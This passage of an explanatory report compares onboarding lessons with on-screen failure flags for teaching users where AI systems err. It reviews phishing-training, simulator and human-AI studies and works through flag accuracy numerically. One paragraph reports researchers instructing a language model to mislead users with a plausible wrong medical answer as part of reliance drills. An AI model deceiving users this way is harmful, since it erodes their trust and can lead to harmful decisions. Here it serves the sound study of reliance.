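Ho and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lain and colleagues in which people trained after failing a phishing test later did no better than people who were only emailed a warning about the consequences of failing again. If a warning works as well as training, many of those who failed may have known how to spot phishing but not been looking for it. An AI user could likewise name the failure region in a quiz and still accept an error from it when busy. To find out whether onboarding has lasted, developers should therefore test users during ordinary work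 as well as with a quiz.

### Refreshers and when to give them

Six months after the tutorial, Reinheimer and colleagues gave four more groups of employees a reminder before testing them. One group read a text, another read a shortened text, and a third watched a video. The fourth explored two sample emails by moving the mouse over marked areas. Most people spent about seven to ten minutes on the longer reminders and a little over three on the shortened text.

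Immediately after the reminders, the groups given the three longer ones averaged a *d*′ between 1.6 and 1.8, clearly better than employees before the tutorial. The group given the short text averaged 1.56, which was not a clear improvement. None of the reminders restored *d*′ to the 2.13 reached after the tutorial, but they took a small fraction of the tutorial's time.

After another six months, the researchers retested the employees whose results they could link. The groups given the three longer reminders averaged between about 1.8 and 2.0, compared with 1.55 for the group given only the tutorial. Reinheimer and colleagues recommended the video and the interactive emails, and the office decided to send them to all staff every six months. It is doubtful that these work better than the plain text, however, because the reminders did not differ significantly and each final group had only 12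 to 17 people. The main tests also compared reminded employees with employees who had not yet had any training, so they are weaker evidence that a reminder is better than no reminder.

Reinheimer and colleagues argue for reconsidering the interval in standards that require training every 12 months, such as the one for companies that handle payment cards. For an AI system, the timing of reminders should also depend on when users encounter its failure regions. A radiologist who encounters one every day, and finds out each time whether the AI was right, gets enough practice from her work. A driver who encounters fog only in winter would gain more from a reminder in October than from one in April, even if each came six months after the previous one.

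Beggiato and colleagues suggest that tutoring software in the car could deliver such reminders. With a reminder, unlike a failure flag, the driver still has to recognise the fog when it comes. People may also learn to dismiss reminders that appear too often, as they do with alerts.

A refresher should address what the user has lost. Repeating the rule may be enough for someone who has forgotten it. If a user has driven through fog 20 times without trouble, also telling her how often the system has failed for other drivers would help, since her own drives included no failures.

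### Drills with planted errors

A drill lets the user experience a failure, which drivers can do safely in a simulator. In *Change in Mental Models of ADAS in Relation to Quantity and Quality of Exposure* (2023), Pradhan, Roberts and colleagues had people complete four simulator drives about a week apart, with situations that were difficult or unusual for adaptive cruise control. According to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, people who met both rare and routine cases understood the system better than those who met only routine ones.

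*Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes an exercise, modelled on simulated phishing, for people who use AI advice at work. An organisation secretly makes some of the AI's answers worse and checks whether users reject them. For example, a senior doctor might alter a language model's diagnoses and see whether medical students report the mistakes. The model can also produce the errors itself. When Hunter and colleagues instructed one to mislead the user, it gave a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question about heart sounds, with a plausible explanation.

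Hunter and colleagues also describe the risks of these drills. A user may act on a planted error and harm someone, so the organisers must be able to step in before that happens. In settings such as nuclear weapons command, Hunter and colleagues would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Staff may become anxious about being tricked, start rejecting good advice, or turn to an AI tool that their employer doesn't monitor. To limit these effects, the organisers should explain the exercise to users afterwards.

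That explanation makes it difficult to teach failure regions with planted errors, because a planted error shows only that the employer plants errors, while a real failure is strong evidence that a warning is true. The organisers could pair the drill with a real mistake that the AI made in the same region. The planted errors should also be in the region that the user needs to remember, because users who see errors scattered at random may learn to distrust the AI everywhere, including where it is better than they are.

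A study at UC San Diego Health suggests that training people right after they make a mistake may have only modest benefits. Ho and colleagues randomly assigned employees to see either a training page or an uninformative error page whenever they clicked a simulated phishing link. Across the ten emails, the failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower in the groups that received training. More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds. In a typical month, only about a tenth of employees clicked the link, so the rest saw no training that month, although 56% of all employees failed at least once over the eight months.

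People who completed an interactive page had 19% lower odds of failing later than people who were offered one but didn't complete it. This may be because careful employees are more likely to finish a training page, but Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who completed a page of plain advice showed no such benefit. An organisation that runs AI drills could reach more people by giving everyone the short lesson afterwards, including those who caught the error.

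Drill results are also easy to misread. The share of employees who clicked ranged from 1.8% for an email about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about holiday policy. If failures fall from one month to the next, the later test may just have been easier. To find out whether users are improving, the organisers need to give the same planted errors to a comparable untrained group.

### When an update makes the lesson false

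Refreshers and drills help only if the original lesson is still correct. But developers change AI systems after onboarding, and an update can remove one failure region and create another.

Suppose a user working alone gets 20 of 100 law questions and 20 of 100 medical questions wrong. The AI gets 40 of the law questions wrong but only 5 of the medical ones. Onboarding teaches the user to ignore the AI on law and use it on medicine, which leaves 20 + 5 = 25 errors. The developer then updates the AI, which now gets 5 law questions and 15 medical questions wrong, so its own errors fall from 45 to 20. A user who still follows the old rule makes 20 + 15 = 35 errors, ten more than before the update. If onboarding were updated to teach the user to use the AI on both subjects, the user would make only 20.

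The update causes problems in both subjects. On law, the user rejects advice that has become good, which is under-reliance. On medicine, the AI is still better than the user, but it is wrong three times as often as the user has learned to expect. For this reason, Bansal and colleagues argue that developers should judge an update partly by whether it introduces errors in cases where users have learned to trust the AI. The person and the AI together may do better with a slightly less accurate update that stays correct in those cases.

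When an update fixes a weakness that onboarding warned about, a user who has forgotten the warning may adapt more easily than one who remembers it well. For example, someone who never consults the AI on law because of the warning can't discover that it has improved. Discounting a warning is dangerous while the warning is true, but becomes useful once it is out of date. A refresher that repeats the original lesson after the update would do harm by restoring a belief that experience had begun to correct.

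Developers therefore need to check each lesson against the current version of the AI before repeating it. IntegrAI's measure of gain could help, because it starts from people's present habits. If users still ignored the AI on law after the update, new records of their decisions would show a gain for the rule "use the AI here". But collecting those records takes time, and a developer that updates its model every few weeks may release another version before the new lesson is ready. The developer must also reach everyone who took the old course, including those who would not choose to take another.

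## How a flag is triggered and how often it is right

When an update changes where an AI fails, a developer who relies on flags can change the software that triggers them, while one who relies on onboarding has to teach every user again. But that software can miss a case in a failure region or flag a case that the AI handles well. How often it does either depends on what it measures and where the developer sets the threshold.

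### What sets off a flag

A flag can appear when a case falls in a region that an algorithm has learned from past decisions. IntegrAI, which supplies lessons for onboarding, can also trigger flags this way. When a new case and the AI's answer fall within a region's radius, Mozannar and colleagues' dashboard puts the region's description and the advice to use or ignore the AI next to that answer.

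The radius is the threshold, and the algorithm chooses it within limits that the developer sets on the region's size. In one test, Mozannar and colleagues aimed for regions that each held between 1% and 20% of the cases. With 7,000 photos on record, a weakness that affects only 30 would be too small to form its own region. The trigger also misses weaknesses that never came up in the records.

In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) used a decision tree to find regions where an AI might fail. The AI used details such as age, education and working hours to predict whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They then trained the tree, which sorts cases through a series of simple tests, to predict whether the AI would be right. Each group at the end of the tree is a possible failure region. The tree had 517 nodes and was ten levels deep, which is far too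 much to teach in onboarding, but software can apply it immediately.

However, the best version of the tree was right only 66% of the time about whether the AI had made a mistake. One reason may be that the tree learned from the same data as the AI, and the AI was right on 90% of those cases but only 80% of new ones. Its errors on the training data may therefore not have been representative of the errors users would see.

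A flag can also appear when an input is unlike the data from which the AI learned. This trigger needs no record of failures, only the input and a summary of the training data. The simplest version checks whether each value lies within the range seen in training, but that overlooks unusual combinations. A common remedy is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how values vary together. For two values, its square is

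*D*² = (*z*₁² − 2*ρz*₁*z*₂ + *z*₂²) / (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *z*₁ and *z*₂ are how many standard deviations each value is from its average, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two values.

Suppose an AI predicts the prices of flats, and floor area and number of rooms have a correlation of 0.8. A flat that is two standard deviations above average on both has a *D*² of about 4.4. A flat that is two standard deviations above average on area and two below on rooms has a *D*² of 40, because large flats rarely have so few rooms. If the values follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 9.2 flags only 1% of flats like those in the training data. It would flag the second flat but not the first.

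A flag triggered by unusual inputs misses errors on inputs that look ordinary. In the imaginary medical task that Vicente and Matute used, the AI failed on one of six mixes of colours, and that mix was as common as the others. If it had been equally common in the training data, a test for unusual inputs would have missed all of those errors. The trigger also raises false alarms when the AI handles an unusual input correctly.

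The third option is a fixed operating limit. Makers of driving systems define an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is designed to work. Software compares a measurement, such as visibility in metres, with a limit the maker chose from tests. Limits like this can work for text too. To simulate weaknesses in an AI that spots fake hotel reviews, Cabrera and colleagues used reviews of under 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks.

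Rules with a fixed limit are easy to explain, so a developer can use the same rule in onboarding. But a rule that flags reviews under 50 words will flag one of 49 words and not one of 50, although the two are probably about equally hard for the AI. A fixed limit also depends on accurate measurement. A car that uses its cameras to judge fog may not detect that the fog has impaired them, which is one of the possibilities NHTSA raised about Tesla's crashes.

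| Trigger | What goes in | Threshold | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned region | The case and often the AI's answer | Distance from a region's centre, or a group's error rate | Weaknesses that are rare or absent in past records |
| Unlike the training data | The input and a summary of the training data | How unusual an input must be | Errors on ordinary inputs |
| Operating limit | A measurement, such as visibility | A number chosen from tests | Failures inside the limit and faulty measurements |

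A trigger based on known regions of failure cannot flag a region that nobody has identified. If nobody has noticed that a question-answering model is weak on maritime law, neither a learned region nor a fixed rule will cover those questions. A test for unusual inputs might catch them if the training data contained little maritime law, but not if it contained plenty of incorrect material on the subject. The user then faces a silent failure, which is an AI error without an alert.

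### A worked example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 cases, the AI gets 100 wrong. One failure region contains 150 of the cases and 60 of the errors, so the AI is wrong 40% of the time there and about 5% of the time elsewhere.

The software that matches cases to the region has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 135 of the 150 cases in the region. It also mistakenly flags 4% of the 850 cases outside it, or 34, for a total of 169 flags. If it flags right and wrong answers at the same rate within each group, about 56 of the flagged cases are AI errors, with 54 in the region and about two outside it.

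The positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases in which the AI is wrong. Here it is 56 out of 169, or about 33%, so the other two thirds of flags are false alarms. About 44 errors get no flag, most of them outside the region.

Better matching would not help much. Even if the software flagged every case in the region and nothing else, only 40% of its flags would be right, because the AI handles the other 60% of cases correctly. To make flags more accurate, the developer needs a narrower description of where the AI fails. For example, "questions about law" might become "questions about recent changes in tax law".

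The developer can also move the threshold. With a learned region, a smaller radius gives fewer flags and a larger one gives more. The table shows what might happen in the same 1,000 cases:

| Threshold | Region marked | Other cases marked | Flags | AI errors flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.5% | 94 | 36 | 38% |
| Original | 90% | 4% | 169 | 56 | 33% |
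| Loose | 98% | 15% | 275 | 65 | 24% |

Moving from the original threshold to the loose one adds about 106 flags and covers nine more errors, which is more than eleven extra flags for each additional error covered. That may be worthwhile if a check takes seconds and an error could kill someone, but not if a check takes an hour and an error costs a few dollars.

When a failure region is rare, a larger share of flags are false alarms. Suppose the region holds only 15 of the 1,000 cases and six errors, and the AI's accuracy elsewhere is unchanged. At the original threshold, the software raises about 53 flags, 39 of them on cases outside the region. The positive predictive value falls to about 14%, although the software is just as accurate. A driver who rarely encounters fog could therefore find most fog warnings wrong, even with a good detector.

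A false alarm in this sense can still be good advice. If an expert working alone would get 90% of the flagged cases right, she should rely on her own judgement in all of them, including the two thirds where the AI is right.

### How many errors each method catches

For a rough comparison with onboarding, suppose that a user in the same example has taken the course. She has a 0.8 chance of remembering the region, a 0.6 chance of recognising a case that belongs to it and a 0.7 chance of acting correctly. She catches about 20 of the 60 errors in the region (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 60).

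A user with flags and no onboarding sees a flag on 54 of those errors. If she also acts correctly 70% of the time, she catches about 38. This assumes she catches none of the six errors the software misses.

Onboarding catches only about 10 errors if forgetting makes users half as likely to remember the lesson. If users grow tired of alerts and respond correctly only half as often, flags catch about 19 errors, roughly as many as onboarding did when the lesson was fresh. In this example, flags catch more errors than fresh onboarding as long as users respond correctly to more than 37% of the flags that fall on errors in the region.

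Flags also take more of the user's attention. The user with onboarding would remember and recognise about 72 of the 150 cases in the region, and the AI would be right in about 43 of them. The user with flags is alerted to 169 cases, and the AI is right in about 113. Onboarding therefore also leads the user to doubt correct answers, but fewer of them, because she overlooks about half of the region.

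All these probabilities are invented, and the comparison depends most on the chance that users recognise a case. If the region is "questions about law", users might recognise nearly every case, and fresh onboarding would catch about 34 errors. If the region is one of the groups at the end of Behzad and colleagues' decision tree, users would recognise hardly any cases.

### Telling unusual inputs from ordinary ones

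A user may know that an AI does badly on unusual inputs and still not know how to treat a particular input. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues report three experiments on this problem, in which participants saw an AI's numerical predictions and could adjust them. The AI did well on inputs like its training data but could go wrong on unusual ones, so the ideal adjustment was larger for those.

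Participants instead adjusted by amounts that were too similar. Suppose an AI sets prices $10,000 too low for ordinary flats and $50,000 too low for unusual ones. Someone who adds $30,000 every time will price ordinary flats $20,000 too high and unusual ones $20,000 too low.

In the first experiment, some participants saw a mixture of ordinary and unusual inputs, while others saw only one kind. Those who saw the mixture adjusted much less well, ending up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than those who saw one kind. The main difficulty therefore seems to have been treating the two kinds differently, which is a problem flags are well suited to.

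The second experiment tested warnings, which told participants that an input's values were unusual, and endorsements, which told them that the values were ordinary. Warnings alone reduced the average distance from the best prediction by 35%, endorsements alone by 28%, and both together by 49%.

The extra benefit of using both warnings and endorsements suggests that people do not fully infer that an input without a warning is ordinary, and that an explicit message helps them do so. If they always made this inference, endorsements should be unnecessary when every unusual input has a warning. However, endorsements may make users less watchful when the AI fails on an ordinary input.

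The third experiment used what DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues call "fringeliers", inputs with values just outside the range of the training data. Warnings and endorsements still helped. This matters because any threshold sorts borderline cases into ordinary or unusual, even when the AI's accuracy changes gradually.

These are the strongest results here in favour of flags, but they measure how close people came to the best prediction, not how many AI errors they caught, so the 35% figure cannot replace the 0.7 chance of acting correctly in the worked example. The messages described the input and left participants to decide how much to adjust, which may be harder for people who know less about the task.

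### Flags that state a known weakness

In 2023, Cabrera and colleagues tested messages about an AI's specific weaknesses in three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images and identifying birds. In each task, one group worked alone, another had an AI, and a third had the same AI with descriptions of its behaviour. Each description appeared with the cases it applied to, which made up 10 of the 30 that each participant judged. The descriptions were therefore failure flags rather than onboarding, so the experiment gives little evidence about what people would remember from a lesson.

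The researchers simulated the AI, so they could set its errors in advance. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only two of five cases in one weak group and one of five in another. Flags appeared on all ten cases in the weak groups and on no others. The AI was wrong on seven of those ten, so the flag's positive predictive value was 70%, about twice that in the worked example.

Even under these favourable conditions, people with flags were not clearly more accurate than people who had the AI without flags. On reviews and birds, they were more accurate than people working alone. On satellite images, the three groups did not clearly differ, but people working alone got about 90% of those images right, which left little room for improvement.

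The three tasks had six weak groups, and people were clearly more accurate with flags than with the AI alone in only one, a pair of woodpecker species. People who had the AI without flags did worse on these birds than people with no AI, because they followed its mistakes. Those who saw flags did better because they could tell the two species apart once they had a reason to look.

The review task shows that a flag can contain useful information that people don't use. Each review was either genuine or fake, so someone told that the AI is 20% accurate on a type of review can choose the opposite answer and be right 80% of the time. Reversing the AI's answers in both weak groups would have given seven right answers out of ten. Participants with flags did not clearly improve on these reviews, and Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the descriptions were not actionable enough. People working alone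 were right only 56% of the time on this task, so relying on their own judgement would not have helped much.

Participants may have needed time to learn how to use the flags. The accuracy of those who had them rose by about 0.6 percentage points with each case on reviews and 0.3 on birds, or roughly 18 and 9 points over the whole task. Cabrera and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than their main results. The task lasted only about 15 minutes, too short to show whether people would stop responding to the flags after months of use.

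### When the message is misleading

Behzad and colleagues tested what happens when information about an AI's weaknesses is wrong. Their 272 participants judged whether each of 40 people earned more than $80,000. One group saw the AI's prediction and its accuracy for similar people, a figure taken from the decision tree. This figure appeared in every case, so it was closer to a confidence score than a flag.

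The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases. The researchers chose the cases so that the displayed accuracy was below the AI's average of 80% in four of these eight, which was a useful hint, and above average in the other four, which was misleading. Compared with people who saw only the AI's prediction, people who also saw the accuracy figure followed wrong advice less often when the figure was low and more often when it was high.

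People who saw the figure still got more answers right (81.5%) than people who had no AI (78%). But people who saw the AI's ordinary confidence score got 82.5% right, and they did not clearly differ from those who saw the figure in how often they followed wrong advice. In this task, learning where the AI failed had no clear advantage over using the AI's own estimate.

The results also show that a missed error can do more harm when the software falsely reassures the user than when it shows no message. A developer who adds endorsements to warnings must therefore consider how often the AI is wrong in the endorsed cases. In the worked example, endorsing all 831 unflagged cases would include endorsing about 44 wrong answers.

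### General notices

A notice under every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes", in effect flags every case. In the worked example, it would have a sensitivity of 100% but a positive predictive value of only 10%, which is the AI's overall error rate.

Experiments on such notices have had weak and mixed results. Vicente and Matute had people read a general warning once before starting. The warning reduced errors in one experiment but had no clear effect on AI-assisted decisions when they repeated the experiment. In the first experiment, 93% of warned participants said they had noticed AI errors, compared with 82% of unwarned participants. A warning may therefore make people more aware of errors without reliably stopping them from following the AI.

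*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the standard ChatGPT warning on medical students making diagnoses. The students were as willing to take the AI's advice with the warning as without it, according to a review, *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026). The review also describes an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which 400 people used a language model for logic problems and numerical estimates. A permanent disclaimer was one of three measures that reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but the measures generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

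*The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that the same standard disclaimer often appears with many types of answer, so users may stop noticing it.

### What a flag should say

A more specific flag can describe a weakness ("This model is often wrong about tax law"), prompt a check ("Compare this answer with the current tax rules") or specify an action ("Do not use this answer"). More specific instructions leave the user less to work out but do more harm if they are wrong.

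In the worked example, the AI is right on two thirds of flagged cases. A user who is told "Do not use this answer" and answers alone will do better only if she would get more than 67% of those cases right. On yes-or-no questions, always choosing the opposite of the AI's answer would raise the number of errors from 56 to 113. Asking the user to check the answer is safer if she has a reliable way to do it. In Cabrera and colleagues' review task, the AI was wrong in most of the flagged cases, so telling users to choose the opposite answer would have worked better than giving them only the accuracy figure.

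Blanchard and colleagues' review separates scepticism (realising an answer may be wrong), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A stated weakness is meant to make users sceptical, a request to check is meant to make them verify, and an instruction is meant to change what they rely on. A message can succeed at one step and fail at the next, for example if a user looks up the tax rules but misreads them.

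The review concludes that warnings about where an AI tends to fail are more promising than general ones. This is plausible, but the review's evidence is thin. It relies partly on Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, which it says improved error detection across three tasks, but flags clearly improved accuracy in only one of the six weak groups. It also cites work by Steyvers and colleagues that made a language model's explanations match its internal confidence, but such explanations are closer to a confidence score than to a warning about a subject.

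The review found no study that compared different categories of content in the same experiment. If researchers test a warning on medical answers, for example, but not on a subject where the AI is more reliable, they cannot tell whether people became more careful because the subject was medicine or would have done so with any warning. A better test would give the same users flagged and unflagged subjects and compare how often they check the answers in each.

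In an experiment by Kim and colleagues that the review describes, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. A flag meant to prompt a check should therefore probably link to a source that makes checking easier, such as the relevant tax rule, instead of adding an explanation from the same AI.

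Developers can find out which part of a flag needs work by recording whether users open the source, find the error and change their decision. If few users open the source, the flag may need to be more noticeable or more specific. If many open it but miss the error, a more noticeable warning is unlikely to help, and developers should make the source easier to compare with the AI's answer.

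## Experiments that compared the two methods

Few researchers have tried both onboarding and failure flags on the same task. Mozannar and colleagues did so in 2023, testing IntegrAI's lessons, on-screen recommendations drawn from the same regions, and the two together. Some driving studies have compared teaching people before a trip with teaching them during it. This is a different comparison, because teaching during a trip eventually stops, while a flag keeps appearing. But two of these studies retested drivers weeks later, which Mozannar and colleagues did not do.

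### Spotting traffic lights

For the traffic-light task, Mozannar and colleagues recruited four groups of 50 people online. The first group judged the blurred road photos with and without the AI's recommendations. The second did the same after taking IntegrAI's lessons. The third took a simpler course, in which people practised on examples chosen by a rival algorithm and got feedback, but never saw a description of a region. The fourth saw the recommendations without taking any lessons.

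The recommendations were IntegrAI's dashboard messages to use or ignore the AI, shown whenever a photo fell in one of ten regions.

The AI alone was right on 79.0% of photos. People scored as follows:

| Condition | Accuracy | Corrected p-value | Pressed "Use AI" | Seconds per photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.5% | 0.455 | | 5.4 |
| AI, no further help | 77.2% | (comparison) | 16.5% | 7.8 |
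| AI and lessons | 82.6% | 0.042 | 25.5% | 5.9 |
| AI and simpler course | 80.4% | 0.261 | 24.4% | 6.8 |
| AI and recommendations | 81.4% | 0.206 | 21.4% | 8.7 |
| AI, lessons and recommendations | 79.9% | 0.268 | 66.5% | 7.6 |

Each p-value compares the group in that row with the people who had the AI and no further help. It is the probability of a difference at least that large if the condition had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. Mozannar and colleagues corrected their p-values upwards because running several tests raises the chance of getting a low one by luck.

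People who took the lessons were right 5.4 percentage points more often than people who had only the AI, or about one extra correct answer in 20 photos. They were also almost two seconds faster.

Only the group given lessons showed a significant improvement, but this doesn't mean lessons worked better than recommendations. The two groups differed by only 1.2 points. Mozannar and colleagues did not report a test of that difference, but their figures imply a standard error of about 2.2 points. The true difference could therefore plausibly range from 3 points in favour of recommendations to nearly 6 in favour of lessons.

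People who had taken the lessons did slightly worse when they also saw recommendations, and took 1.7 seconds longer per photo. They pressed "Use AI" on two thirds of photos, compared with a quarter when they had the lessons alone. Their accuracy was about the same as the AI's 79%, as expected when people hand most decisions to it. Mozannar and colleagues do not explain the jump in AI use, which is puzzling because people who saw recommendations without lessons pressed the button on only 21% of photos.

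It is also unclear what people learned from the lessons. Many descriptions were too vague to tell one photo from another. One described its region as "various scenes of city streets and highways" with varying weather, traffic and signs, which would fit most photos taken from a car. People may have gained more from the practice cases and galleries than from the rules, or they may have just learned to use the AI more often.

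Mozannar and colleagues argue that practice can't be the whole explanation, because the simpler course also included practice and did not significantly improve accuracy. But accuracy after the two courses differed by only 2.2 points, which could easily be chance.

### Answering exam questions

In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, which gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. The questions came from 14 subjects, and people answered 15 in each condition. GPT-3.5 alone was right on 72.9% of questions. The course had seven lessons and no simpler version.

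| Condition | Accuracy | Corrected p-value | Pressed "Use AI" | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 52.8% | below 0.001 | | 30.6 |
| AI, no further help | 75.0% | (comparison) | 40.0% | 23.6 |
| AI and lessons | 74.4% | 0.792 | 40.6% | 21.0 |
| AI and recommendations | 69.8% | 0.101 | 34.2% | 29.5 |
| AI, lessons and recommendations | 73.7% | 0.747 | 34.5% | 22.9 |

The lessons made no clear difference. People who saw recommendations without lessons scored 5.2 points lower than people who had only the AI, a difference of less than one question in 15. This difference is not significant after the correction, although Mozannar and colleagues call it "weakly significant". The p-value would have been about 0.04 without the correction.

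This drop is the basis for a broader claim in MIT News' *Automated system teaches users when to collaborate with an AI assistant*, that people who got recommendations without onboarding performed worse and took longer. The claim matches the results for the exam questions, but on the photos, people who saw only recommendations scored 4.2 points higher than people without them and took about a second longer. Neither difference in accuracy was significant, so the experiments don't show whether recommendations help or harm.

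Mozannar told MIT News that recommendations alone seem to confuse people, and that people also dislike being told what to do. This doesn't easily explain why the photo task showed no sign of harm. Alternatively, reading a recommendation may interrupt people already working through a question and an explanation.

### What everyone had already learned

The people in the "no further help" and "recommendations" groups had some onboarding too, because everyone read the human-AI card before starting. For the exam task, the card listed the AI's accuracy as 42% for global facts, 43% for machine learning and 44% for moral scenarios, compared with 86% for psychology and sociology. People had therefore already read about three failure regions, in words they could easily match to a question, so the lessons could add less.

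People also had little to gain from ignoring GPT-3.5 in those three subjects. Suppose they could answer half the questions there correctly on their own, and followed the AI in the other 11 subjects. Ignoring it in the three weak subjects would raise their accuracy there by 8, 7 and 6 points, but would raise their average across all 14 subjects by only about 1.5 points, too little for an experiment of this size to detect.

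Mozannar and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the lessons didn't help. GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants, so they did well by following its answers. Its explanations also sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, which warned people at the right moment without a flag.

The recommendations could also tell people to rely on the AI, as they did for marketing questions, so they were not pure failure flags either. The published figures combine both kinds of recommendation, so they can't show the effect of warnings alone. In one of Cabrera and colleagues' tasks, people who saw flags were more accurate mainly because they relied more on the AI in cases without a flag, an effect that a single accuracy figure can hide.

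The timing favoured the lessons, because Mozannar and colleagues tested people straight after them. Three months later, much of the benefit might have been gone.

### Scoring the lessons differently

In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) repeated the exam-question lessons but asked people only to predict whether they should use GPT-3.5 for each question, not to answer it. They chose this measure because accuracy can understate what people learned from onboarding. A user may learn that an AI is bad at statistics, ignore its answer to a statistics question, and still get the question wrong.

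Twenty people made predictions for the same 20 questions before and after the lessons. Eighteen of them improved, and the average improvement was large and statistically significant (p = 0.0009). But there was no untaught group for comparison, and some people might have improved just from seeing the questions again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues had first tried recruiting online, as Mozannar and colleagues did, but many of the people Stringham's team recruited this way misunderstood the instructions or gave nonsensical answers.

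The lessons also made predictions worse in some subjects:

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Public relations | 24% | 47% |
| High school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Almost all the subject areas that improved were named in the descriptions people had learned. In the areas that got worse, people seem to have matched questions to descriptions that did not clearly apply. This failure to recognise when a lesson applies occurred within an hour or so of the teaching. With flags, software does the matching, so users could not make this mistake.

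However, software can't make up for a badly described region. Stringham and colleagues tested how well several methods could find weaknesses that the researchers already knew about, using a scale from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). For GPT-3.5's weak mathematics subjects, IntegrAI's descriptions scored 2.4, while giving GPT-4o all of the wrong answers and asking what they had in common scored about 4.5. Mozannar and colleagues used IntegrAI's regions for both lessons and recommendations, so better regions might have improved either method's results.

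### A tutor that speaks during the drive

Driving is a harder test of onboarding than a quiz because drivers have to apply what they know while doing something else. *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor* (Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues, 2020) compared a brochure with a digital tutor in a driving simulator. The 38 participants were students and staff at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The simulated car could steer, control its speed and respond to obstacles, traffic lights, signs and road markings, but the driver had to switch off the automation when it could not handle a situation.

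Half of the participants spent ten minutes reading the brochure before they drove. The other half received the same information about the systems during their first session, from a tutor that used a recorded voice and images on the windscreen. The tutor introduced each system on an empty, straight road. As a difficult situation approached, drivers heard a reminder of the relevant limitation, for example that the car is unreliable in heavy fog and that the weather was about to change. Afterwards, they got feedback on whether they had made the right decision.

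These reminders resemble failure flags because each one accompanied a situation that matched a known limitation. But Boelhouwer and colleagues did not intend the tutor as a warning system. Drivers also heard what the car could do and were never told to switch it off.

Everyone drove ten scenarios in the first session, half of which the car could not handle. They took a ten-minute break and then drove eight more without the tutor. Two weeks later, 11 people from each group came back and drove eight similar scenarios, again without the tutor. The table counts the two kinds of mistake:

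| Session | Left on when unsafe: brochure | Left on when unsafe: tutor | Switched off needlessly: brochure | Switched off needlessly: tutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, with tutor | 27 | 13 | 38 | 33 |
| After ten minutes, no tutor | 16 | 12 | 16 | 14 |
| After two weeks, no tutor | 6 | 2 | 7 | 15 |

In the first session, each group faced about 95 situations in which drivers should have switched the automation off. The brochure group left it on in 28% of them and the tutored group in 14%, a significant difference (p = 0.020). Information given when it is needed can therefore work better than a brochure read minutes earlier. But the tutored drivers also got feedback after each scenario, which may explain part of the difference.

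Nearly all of this advantage came from two situations. When a pedestrian stepped out from behind a bus, 12 drivers who had the brochure had left the automation on, compared with three who had the tutor. When road markings disappeared before a bend, ten drivers with the brochure and two with the tutor had left it on. In the other three situations combined, the tutored drivers did slightly worse, making eight mistakes compared with five by the brochure group.

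Fog was one of those three. Despite a reminder about fog, six of the 19 tutored drivers left the automation on, compared with two in the brochure group. On average, though, tutored drivers took over earlier, about 11 seconds before a possible collision instead of 3.5. Results for a single situation are unreliable with so few drivers, but these make it hard to say that the tutor helped with limitations in general.

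Two weeks later, all 22 returning drivers switched the automation off in fog. Both groups had driven in fog in the two earlier sessions, and the car had crashed whenever a driver left the automation on. A crash is a much more convincing warning than a brochure, which may explain why the brochure group caught up, and why these drivers did better than Zhang and colleagues' participants, whose simulated systems kept working outside their limits. Drivers can't learn about fog by crashing on real roads.

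After two weeks, the tutored group still made fewer unsafe mistakes than the brochure group, but the counts (two against six) are too small to conclude much from this session alone. Across all three sessions, drivers with the brochure were significantly more likely to leave the automation on when it was unsafe (p = 0.030). In the last session, the tutored group switched it off needlessly about twice as often as the brochure group (p = 0.049).

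Boelhouwer and colleagues suggest that the tutor's repeated mentions of limitations made drivers more cautious in general. Someone who switches the automation off at any sign of trouble avoids most unsafe mistakes but also takes over more often when there is no need. For example, some drivers thought nearby buildings might block the car's cameras at an intersection, so they took over even though the car could handle it. Blocked cameras were a real limitation in other scenarios, but the training had not covered how far the cameras could see.

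More caution may still be the better outcome. If leaving the automation on when it is unsafe is ten times as bad as switching it off needlessly, the weighted total of mistakes in the last session is 6 × 10 + 7 = 67 for the brochure group and 2 × 10 + 15 = 35 for the tutored group. If both mistakes are equally bad, the brochure group does better, at 13 against 17.

### The same information before or during the drive

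*First encounters with the automated vehicle* (2023), a simulator study from Dresden University of Technology, isolates timing more carefully. It compared 32 people learning to use a car with two levels of automation. At one level, the driver has to supervise at all times. At the other, the car drives itself in some conditions, and the driver has to take over when prompted.

Half of the participants received instruction before their first drive, and half received the same information during it. Three weeks later, everyone drove again without help. Both groups had adequate mental models and trusted the car, but people who had learned while driving coped better with a failure that triggered no warning.

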